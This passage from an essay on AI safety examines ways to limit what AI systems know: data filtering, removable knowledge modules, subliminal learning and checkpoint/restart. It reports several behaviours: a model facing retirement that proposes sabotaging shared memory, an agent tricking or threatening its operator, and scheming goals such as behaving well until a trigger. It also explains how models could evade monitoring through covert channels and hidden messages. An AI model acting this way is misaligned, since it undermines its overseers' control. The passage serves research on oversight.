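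In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Masking also slowed general learning by about 5–6%, measured in computation. The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched one trained on unfiltered data. This took 92 million tokens of biology after either masking or the strict filter, 85 million after the looser one, and only 13 million after a leading unlearning method.

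A developer can also keep the reserved weights instead of deleting them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off independently, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A laboratory with a legitimate need could use the virology module while the public used a version without it. With filters, each version would require a separate training run.

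In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. It also held up nearly as well as filtering against a small amount of fine-tuning (about half a million tokens), and it worked far better than filtering when the data labels were incomplete. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used the method in any of its production models and may never use it.

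The removal is incomplete. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed stories about deadlines, but the model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model that had never seen them did as well as an ordinary model at 65%. Stories about deadlines use the same words and grammar as other stories, so a model can predict much of them without having seen any. All these results measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it could carry out a dangerous task.

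Removable modules also give up part of what Drexler wanted from knowledge metering. The complete model has learned the dangerous subject, so anyone who steals all its weights gets that knowledge too. The developer therefore has to guard the modules, a problem that filtering the training data avoids.

### Leaving out information about people

The subjects discussed so far are dangerous because people could misuse them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a different reason for leaving something out of training. They were concerned that human models, meaning representations of how people think and behave or of what they want, make it harder for people to check an AI system's work.

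Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a new city, and the plans look good to the people reviewing them. If the system knows nothing about people, it can't tailor a bad plan to please the reviewers, so their approval is fairly good evidence that the plan is good. If it does have a model of people, it may have found a plan that appeals to the reviewers more than it serves the city, so their approval is weaker evidence.

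Kumar and Garrabrant called for more research on systems without human models, while accepting that human models are useful and hard to avoid. A system can learn about people indirectly from anything they have made. Almost every sentence on the web reveals something about how people think, so no filter could remove this information from a language model's training data and leave enough to learn from. A curriculum might exclude it in a field like mathematics or aerodynamics, where Drexler expected his specialists to work in formal notation. The choice of problems would still reveal a little about the people who set them.

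### Leaving out text about misbehaving AI

Language models are also trained on a lot of text about AI, including research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Chen and colleagues suggest removing from the training data papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage, and documents that encourage either. They hope this would make a model less able and less inclined to misbehave.

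The capability argument for filtering resembles the one for filtering weapons research. A model that has read how developers monitor its written reasoning, or how they set up fake opportunities to misbehave, is better prepared to avoid being caught. Rathi and Radford list both subjects as candidates for filtering. However, papers on these subjects are also useful to a model that helps with safety research. Even without them, a capable model might work out from its situation that somebody is testing it.

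Training text may affect a model's inclinations, because the model may imitate the AI characters in it. Tice and colleagues examined this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). According to the summary on O'Brien's page on the discussion site LessWrong, models became less aligned when their initial training included text about misaligned AI, and more aligned when it included artificial text about well-behaved AI. The effects persisted through later training. This supports taking care over the text about AI that models are trained on, but the improvement came from adding text. A model with no information about how AI systems behave would still have to learn how to behave from other sources.

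### When ignorance makes a model harder to control

Some researchers object that a model needs to know about bad behaviour to avoid it. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by training models with about a billion weights on different proportions of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. With suitable interventions, they were less toxic than models trained on less toxic text, at the same level of general ability.

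O'Brien and colleagues accept that filtering can fail in such cases. They examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, differ from precise scientific knowledge. A model can form an insult from ordinary words without training on toxic examples, but it can't so easily produce the details of a laboratory procedure that was missing from its training data. The distinction fits the experiments well, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation.

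Rathi and Radford tested the objection for knowledge. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others normally. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They explain this by saying that the model only had to recognise unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether a combination of familiar words is toxic.

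The model trained on filtered documents did badly at the same task, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. How developers filter therefore affects whether they can control the result. Without refusal training, the filtered models often answered medical questions instead of admitting that they lacked the knowledge. One suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

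Controlling a model through its ability to recognise unfamiliar material also has limits. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse than it at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes both of these medical subjects can train the model to refuse all medical questions, but will have trouble getting it to treat the two subjects differently.

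## What a learner can infer from the information it was allowed

Filters and curricula control what a learner reads, but the learner can also infer things from what it has read. Drexler conceded that it can be very hard to judge how far such inference can reach when informal knowledge of the world is involved. Others have tried to say how far, and their answers differ widely.

### Three frames of a falling apple

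In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, stars begin to flicker, one a second, in a pattern that adds up to about four million bits. Scientists work out that the pattern is a picture of another universe, and as more pictures arrive over the decades they infer its laws of motion. Eventually they understand the senders well enough to trick them into building machines for humanity. The senders, who think far more slowly than humans, never notice. The humans represent an AI, and the senders represent the people who built it.

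Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He argues that the laws of physics are not very complicated, so a mind that could search all the simple theories would find them early. He accepts that the available data limit what any mind can infer. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and data unrelated to a quantity carry no information about it. But he thinks human scientists are so far from this limit that it offers little reassurance.

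The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the first few frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds, and might reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions. But the frames are so alike that once the AI knows the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

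The video also doesn't show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The AI sees only apples falling side by side, as it would if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal then reveals that the post's own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

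The two are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the AI would have the theory on its list, while titotal asks whether it would have good reason to believe the theory and could use it. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a preference for simple theories can make up for missing observations. Yudkowsky thinks it largely can. titotal answers that the same preference favours even simpler theories, such as a constant downward pull, until some observation contradicts them. The observations that count against Newton's theory, of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, came from telescopes.

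titotal has the better argument about the three frames, but Yudkowsky's weaker claim still matters to anyone who wants to limit what an AI knows. A learner that has narrowed the laws of gravity to 1,000 equally plausible candidates needs only ten more bits to find the right one, and a stray table of planetary positions could supply them. titotal also expects that no real AI would have as little information as the one in the example.

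### What computation cannot supply

The ten bits follow from a general rule: separating N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Suppose that the access code to a computer is eight random lowercase letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such codes, so identifying the right one takes 37.6 bits. Suppose also that only 20 bits of the learner's data depend on the code. Those bits can take at most 2²⁰ different values, and however long the learner thinks, it can turn each value into only one best guess. At most 2²⁰ of the possible codes can therefore lead it to the right answer, and its chance of success is at most

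2²⁰ ÷ 26⁸ ≈ 1 in 200,000.

Trying codes on the computer changes this figure, because each refusal is new information. A faster processor doesn't change it, and neither does guessing at random.

The possibilities also have to be equally likely given everything the learner knows. If an employee chose the code, "password" is much more likely than "qzkvwmxj", and a learner that knows how people choose passwords needs far fewer bits.

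A learner with enough bits may still not find the answer, because extracting it may take too much computation, as with recovering the seed of a pseudorandom number generator. The rule can therefore show that a learner lacks a fact, but not that it will discover one.

### Why data give away more than their topic

In practice, it is hard to count the bits that bear on a secret, because data carry information about everything that influenced them. Suppose developers want to hide a patient's identity. Singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits. The patient's sex supplies 1 bit, and the date of birth supplies 14.8 if birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. A home town of 20,000 people narrows the candidates by a factor of 400,000, which adds 18.6 bits. The total is 34.4 bits, so these details will usually fit only one person. A learner that has also read a population register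 can look up the name, although neither the medical record nor the register alone identifies the patient.

Whether developers can safely leave out a fact therefore depends on what else they include. One of Drexler's examples of contingent knowledge is the mass of the electron. Developers can safely leave it out if the learner is a theorem prover that studies only pure mathematics. Proofs about prime numbers would be the same if electrons were heavier, so they contain no information about the mass. Even if someone told the learner the power of ten, its chance of guessing the first eight digits would be about one in 90 million.

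For a learner that studies physics, the same exclusion fails. Suppose that the developers delete the electron's mass from every textbook, but leave in quantum theory, Planck's constant h, the speed of light c and the fine-structure constant α (about 1/137, a measure of the strength of electromagnetism). Somewhere in the data, an astronomer mentions that hydrogen gives off red light with a wavelength λ of 656.47 nanometres. According to the simplest quantum theory of the hydrogen atom, the electron's mass is

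m = 72h ÷ (5α²cλ) ≈ 9.104 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms,

which is within 0.1% of the true value. A filter that searched for statements about the electron's mass would have had no reason to remove a remark about the colour of a gas cloud.

### Facts that no training document states

A physicist would do this calculation on paper, where others can see it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can make similar inferences while it trains, recovering censored knowledge from hints scattered across many documents.

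In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a place the model had learned about in earlier training. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added some noise to the distances. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average, with none of the statements in its context and without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions about the city. When asked about a typical food there, it gave the right answer a probability of 57% on average, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

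The statements contained more than enough information, since three accurate distances fix a point on the globe. Notably, ordinary training combined them. Another task required more evidence, since it takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias. But the researchers could identify the coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

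Models also learned to define and invert simple functions, such as x + 14, from pairs of inputs and outputs. They did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the examples mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

Auditing a curriculum document by document can miss a fact like this, because no single document contains it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't help either if the model makes the inference during training. However, the city experiment only required the model to connect a new label to a place it already knew. A model that had never read about a laboratory procedure would have to work out the procedure itself, which is much harder. The researchers also supplied thousands of clean hints about each city, whereas real hints would be scattered among irrelevant text. They thought the models of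 the time were unlikely to make such inferences in dangerous situations. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. It also cites evidence that models can describe behaviours they learned in training.

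### Traits carried by unrelated numbers

A list of distances is visibly about a city, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that models can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often says the cat.

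Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, and they proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose that both start from the same weights and that the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how strongly the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

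Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned to imitate the teacher's three spare outputs, using only random noise as input. It then recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

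When the researchers trained the teacher in much larger steps, its weights moved far from the shared starting point. The teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student did no better than chance. They estimated that the spare outputs held almost as much information about the digits as before (1.79 bits instead of 1.84), but the student could no longer use it.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is in language models. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adjustment to them. The effect was strongest for adjustments of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instructions as in training,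 but in only 12.9% without them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, as they report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They also used open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, to test which features the teacher and student have to share for the effect to occur. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they tried many training settings and counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model with no special preference.

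| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
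| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is therefore much stronger when the models share a starting point, but it can occur when they don't. The last column includes only the students that beat every control, so it overstates the effect for a typical pair of different models.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the preference is transmitted through how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers. Pythia students still picked up 40–92% as much of the preference as they did from the original lists, and OLMo students picked up 5–36% as much. Earlier researchers had found that similar changes removed most of the effect in models trained to follow instructions.

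Developers who filter by visible content will find no objectionable line in the number lists. Testing the student for the trait they have in mind may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that number lists can strengthen a related trait more than the teacher's own trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers had each student produce the training data for the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. The paper also cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry a trait between models with different architectures.

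Developers therefore need to know which model wrote a text as well as what it contains, especially when the text is artificial training data from a model that has knowledge the learner is meant to lack. A learner that starts from its own random weights has some protection, which is a further reason to copy an unlearned model into a fresh network, as Lee and colleagues did. So far, the experiments with language models have mostly transferred simple preferences. Choosing one animal out of 1,000 takes ten bits, while a detailed laboratory procedure would take thousands. These experiments don't show that number lists can pass on anything that detailed.

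### Models that have read nothing recent

Language models trained only on old text offer a more natural test of inference, because people know what happened next. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Others it lists include Ranke-4B, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with one version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Economists use such models to test forecasting methods, since a model trained on text about a stock market crash can't be used to test whether it would have predicted the crash.

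Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and similar models about 1,744 historical events. Events are very hard to infer from earlier text, so a model that gives the correct year and details of an event after its cut-off was probably trained on text about it. One version of TypewriterLM gave both correctly for about one of the 1,168 events after its cut-off (0.1%).

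The researchers traced two of the model's leaked answers, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a mistake in the library records. For journals and other series, the recorded date can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Another model, Talkie-1930, correctly named the US president of 1936.

The low leakage rate is only weak evidence that the training text excluded later events. The same version of TypewriterLM gave the year and correct details for only 6.2% of the events *before* its cut-off, so it may have been trained on text about many later events without being able to recall them. Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights, did so for 34.5% of the events before its own cut-off.

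Later knowledge can also get in when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they usually take the examples from modern sources. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) used a language model to look for any information that would have been unavailable or irrelevant before 2000. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a looser check, for facts that could become outdated. The instructions for this check give "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example of a harmless sentence, although React 18 dates from 2022 and a model with an earlier cut-off shouldn't know about it. Luo and colleagues argue that removing later facts is not enough, because the style of a modern model's answers also carries modern assumptions. They therefore built every answer from words in a historical document, plus a short list of grammatical words.

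None of this yet shows how much a model can infer about the future. Scientific discoveries would be a better test than events, since they depend less on chance. Luo and colleagues mention the "Einstein test", which asks whether an AI that knows only the physics from before general relativity could arrive at the theory. This is much easier than Yudkowsky's task, because the AI would have a library instead of three frames, and by 1913 that library included special relativity and the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. TypewriterLM is too weak for the test. It correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, so its failure would not be evidence about a more capable learner. If a stronger model succeeded, its developers would still have to rule out that it had learned the theory from a misdated physics journal in its training data.

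## Restarting from a saved state after each task

After training, a system still takes in information from the tasks people give it. If one task mentions a patient's sex, another the date of birth and a third the home town, a system that remembers all three can often identify the patient. Checkpoint/restart prevents the system from combining these facts by making it forget each task before it starts the next.

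### The procedure

The operators of the system repeat a short cycle:

1. Save the system's state, S₀, once its teaching is complete.
2. Load S₀ into a clean environment.
3. Supply one task, xᵢ.
4. Collect the answer, yᵢ.
5. Discard the changed state, Sᵢ.
6. Return to step 2 for the next task.

In a system that keeps learning, each task starts from the state the last one left behind, so (yᵢ, Sᵢ) = run(Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), and an answer can depend on every task so far. With restarts,

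(yᵢ, Sᵢ) = run(S₀, xᵢ),

and the answer depends only on the checkpoint and the current task. Drexler adds that starting from a fixed state makes a system behave consistently, which helps with debugging. If an answer is wrong, engineers can load the same state, supply the same task and watch the error happen again. (If the system uses random numbers, they also have to save the seed that generates them.)

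The state includes much more than the weights:

| What to reset | What it could carry into the next task |
|---|---|
| Weights | Anything the system learned by training during the task |
| Optimiser state | Running averages of recent adjustments, which the training algorithm uses to choose the next one |
| Context | The text of the task and the system's own working |
| Files | Notes, logs and databases that the system wrote or changed |
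| Caches | Results that software keeps so that it doesn't have to compute them again |
| Task environment | Changes to the machine, the user accounts or the simulated world in which the system worked |

The optimiser state matters only if the system trains during its tasks, but then it can be larger than the weights. Adam, a popular training algorithm, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. Caches can reveal information even to a system that can't read them, because an unusually fast reply suggests that an earlier task involved the same request.

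Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) discusses how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak the data it works on. Its first rule is that the program "must be memoryless", meaning that it can't preserve information from one call to the next. This rule isn't enough, because the program can still signal to another one running at the same time. It can switch between heavy computing and heavy input and output, which changes the speed of the whole machine in a way the other program can observe. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable. Operators who run several copies of an AI system at once therefore have to isolate the copies from one another, because resetting them after a task doesn't stop them from exchanging messages during it.

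A shared resource can connect systems more directly. In a scenario from *The Missing Half* (2026), researchers told a small programming model that it was in training, that the company planned to retire it, and that its only chance was to affect other models' training through a shared memory system. The model proposed inserting code that would use much more memory. The prompt practically suggested this, so the response is weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted. But training each model in an isolated environment would have removed the opportunity.

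### What the operators let through

A full reset carries nothing forward. Drexler also describes a more relaxed policy that keeps the products of a task in a standard, compact form, such as mathematical theorems, digital circuits or mechanical designs. He doesn't discuss a policy of letting the system accumulate information freely, but he implies it in his description of a path to an unsafe agent, where the system gains broad knowledge of the world.

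If at most b bits pass between consecutive tasks, n handovers pass at most nb bits. With a full reset, b is zero. Otherwise, even a small allowance per task can add up to a lot. At 100 bits per task, a system that performs 10,000 tasks passes on at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is enough for about 20,000 words of uncompressed English text.

How much of this total a system has when it starts a task depends on whether the operators add to the record or replace it. If the system receives only a note from the previous task, everything it knows about earlier tasks has to fit in that note, so it starts with at most b bits. A growing library, such as the design catalogue Drexler suggests for engineering, can hold up to nb bits.

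Standard forms help keep b small. They also leave less room for hidden messages, a benefit Drexler doesn't discuss. If a theorem can be written in 1,024 equivalent ways, a system can convey ten bits by choosing among them. Permitting only one form prevents this, but the system can still convey information by choosing which theorem to prove, if the task leaves that open.

The policy suits mathematics better than engineering, because a design reflects what somebody wanted, whereas a theorem about prime numbers is true whatever the world is like. The thickness of a submarine's hull, for example, gives a fair idea of how deep its owners intend to go. Later copies of the system could learn a good deal about its customers from a library of such designs.

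### Removing the ability to learn

Developers can also produce a specialist that has little ability to learn from its tasks in the first place. Drexler calls this *secondary distillation*. After teaching the specialist, they search for the shortest system S that can do its job:

minimise |S| subject to score(S, t) ≥ s for every test t in its field.

In the original distillation, the system had lessons before each test, so it needed the ability to learn. Here it takes the tests without lessons. It still needs its knowledge of the field, but the machinery for learning new subjects adds length without improving the score, so the search favours versions without that machinery.

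The length measure can also have the opposite effect. AlphaZero's learning algorithm and the rules of chess are far shorter than its trained weights, so the shortest program that plays chess well might train itself from scratch before its first move. A limit on running time would rule out such a program. Drexler suggests that the measure for specialists should weigh the resources they use against their performance, which would have a similar effect.

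Some specialists need to learn in order to work, such as an engineering system that has to take in each new specification. Restarting these systems is still useful because it erases what they learned from the task. Secondary distillation offers some protection if an operator forgets to restart.

### A lock with four digits

How much forgetting hinders a system depends on what it could have learned from its failures. Suppose a system tries to open a lock that has a four-digit code. All 10,000 codes are equally likely, and each task allows one try.

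If the lock shows only whether it has opened, a searcher that remembers its failures never repeats a code. The right code is equally likely to be anywhere in its list of 10,000, so the searcher needs (1 + 10,000) ÷ 2 = 5,000.5 tries on average. A searcher that forgets its failures has to pick a code at random each time. Each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so this searcher needs 10,000 tries on average, only about twice as many.

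Now suppose that the lock reports how many leading digits are right. The searcher that remembers can start with 0000 and, after each failure, raise the first wrong digit by one. Finding a digit takes between zero and nine failures, or 4.5 on average. The whole code therefore takes

4 × 4.5 + 1 = 19 tries on average, and at most 4 × 9 + 1 = 37.

The searcher that forgets receives the same kind of report but loses it before the next try, so it still needs 10,000 tries on average. Its chance of opening the lock within 37 tries is about 0.4%. Forgetting is a much greater handicap here because a partly correct try gives useful information. Partial successes also guide a lot of useful work, such as improving a design from one test to the next, so restarts can hinder legitimate users too.

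The searcher needs only 14 bits of memory to get the full advantage, because that is enough to store which code to try next and so continue from where it stopped. A retention policy that let through a single short number would therefore remove the protection completely.

The protection also depends on how much the system can do within one task. If a task allows 37 tries, the system can open the lock without remembering anything from earlier tasks, and if it allows 19, the system has a 53% chance of opening it. Operators therefore have to limit what a system can do within a task as well as what it keeps afterwards.

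A system that guesses a lock's code without remembering earlier attempts needs fresh random numbers after each restart. If the checkpoint includes the random seed and the task is always the same, the system tries the same code every time. It then never opens the lock unless its first guess is right, which is unlikely.

### How information gets around a reset

People may keep a system's answers after it restarts. If an operator lists the failed codes in the instructions for the next task, the searcher that forgets can do as well as one that remembers. Operators may pass on information deliberately, but an answer can also contain information they haven't noticed. Because all the copies start from the same checkpoint, a choice of wording that means something to one copy will probably mean the same to the next.

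A system can also change something that the operators don't reset. It might post a note on a public web page and find it again in a later task. Restricting the system to answers in a formal notation prevents this, but its answers can still have lasting effects. If people build a bridge from its design, for example, later tasks may be about that bridge.

If developers record a model's answers and train its next version on them, the new checkpoint can contain information from earlier tasks that restarting had erased. Checking the records for sensitive content may not be enough, because subliminal learning can pass on traits that aren't visible in the text. This effect is strongest when the model that produced the text and the model trained on it have the same starting point, as they do when a checkpoint is trained on its own answers.

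Developers may also run several versions of a system and keep the one that performs best. Choosing one version out of 16 conveys at most four bits, so a choice every week adds no more than 208 bits a year. That much information is too little to describe much of the world, but it can be enough to favour one kind of behaviour over another, including behaviour whose benefits appear only in later tasks.

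### Incentives that outlast a task

A system that remembers nothing about earlier tasks may still act in ways that benefit later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and *revealed* if the learner would pick it up with enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

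They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point in the current round and adds one point to the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −½. The learner can't observe its previous move, and its strategy is a single number that determines its probability of defecting. Training rewards it only for the current round, in which defecting is always better.

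Learners with ordinary training almost always defected, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that cooperates a lot is often benefiting from its previous move when the learners are scored, so the procedure is more likely to copy it.

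Cooperation also appeared without any selection among learners. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The algorithm tends to repeat its last move, so it cooperates mostly in the good rounds that follow cooperation and defects mostly in the bad rounds that follow defection. Its reward estimates for the two actions can therefore end up about equal.

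These learners kept their strategies from round to round, so the experiment isn't an exact model of checkpoint/restart. But under population-based training, the incentive came from a change to the environment and a choice among versions, both of which can persist when the system itself is reset. If the operators also restored the game to the same position before every round, cooperating would bring no later benefit, so the incentive would be absent rather than just hidden.

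When the environment cannot be restored, Krueger and colleagues suggest rotating the learners among several copies of it, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to a different learner. Rotation brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most versions of the game, though cooperation still reached 20% in one version with a small population. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where the choice of articles changed readers' interests and influenced which readers stayed. Population-based training made the service there better at predicting what readers would click, but it also changed the readers faster. The extra change appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a weak system could pass a test of this kind that a stronger one would fail.

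Developers can easily misjudge how far ahead training encourages a system to look. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), separates the *intuitive* episode, a natural unit such as one game or one conversation, from the *incentivised* episode, the period over which training pressures a system to optimise results. A reset between games can lead developers to assume wrongly that the two are the same. For example, suppose that they have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the last game. This favours any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last. Carlsmith thinks that such selection may be much weaker than the direct effect of training.

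Even if training rewards nothing beyond the current task, the system may acquire a longer-term goal. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, and the agent learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. That goal may earn just as much reward during training. If the checkpoint already contains such a goal, every restart restores it. The system would forget its progress on any plan, but its copies could all follow the same rule, such as behaving well until a task mentions a particular event.

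### Remembering without an incentive to affect later tasks

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, take almost the opposite approach to checkpoint/restart. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, remembers every past episode but cares only about the current one. At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, it chooses actions to maximise

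V = E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁ | h],

where r is the reward at each step and h is everything that has happened in this and all earlier episodes. Its memory is in h, which keeps growing, while the sum of rewards stops at the end of the episode.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the rewards are final. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase the total reward that BoMAI is maximising.

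BoMAI has to learn this, but its experience also fits a different theory, that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. If it acted on that theory, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to simulate an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial probability by a number β below 1. With β = ½, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less likely at the start. They expect a model that tracks the outside world during the episode to need more cells than one that treats it as frozen.

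They prove that, with a strong enough penalty, BoMAI will probably eventually become and remain unambitious. The proof assumes that accurate models of the dangerous kind always need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. They offer only informal arguments for the period before the agent has learned enough. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

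The operator is also a weak point. BoMAI gains from convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. It could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would not be credible, because the operator could avoid the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room. This seems too confident if BoMAI can influence the operator without the operator realising it.

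BoMAI's memory would make it more useful than a system that restarts. Cohen and colleagues expect that it could learn enough about cancer from the data an operator supplies to propose groundbreaking research, and it could keep building on that knowledge in later episodes. But its safety depends on its incentives being exactly as its designers intended. If the incentives were wrong, the agent could use everything it had learned over many episodes, including about its operators. A system restarted from a nearly empty checkpoint would have little more than its current task to work with.

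## Memory in present-day AI agents and the cost of removing it

BoMAI is a theoretical design, but companies already sell agents that keep information between tasks. In commercial usage, an agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), persistent memory has become a standard component of such agents. Programming assistants reuse what they have read of a codebase, web agents keep their browsing history, and personal assistants keep long-term notes about their users. Most developers are thus moving away from checkpoint/restart, because erasing this information makes their products less useful.

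### What a new session clears

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with a fresh context, but its documentation describes two kinds of text file that carry information from one session to the next. People write the first kind, called CLAUDE.md, to record things they would otherwise have to explain again, such as the command that builds the program. The agent writes the second kind, called auto memory, based on its users' corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session.

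| What the agent retains | Where it is | What happens in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation so far | Context | It is gone |
| Instructions that people wrote | Text files | They load again |
| The agent's own notes | Text files | They load again |
| Changes to the project's code and documents | The user's disk | They are still there to read |
| What the model learned in training | Weights | It stays the same |

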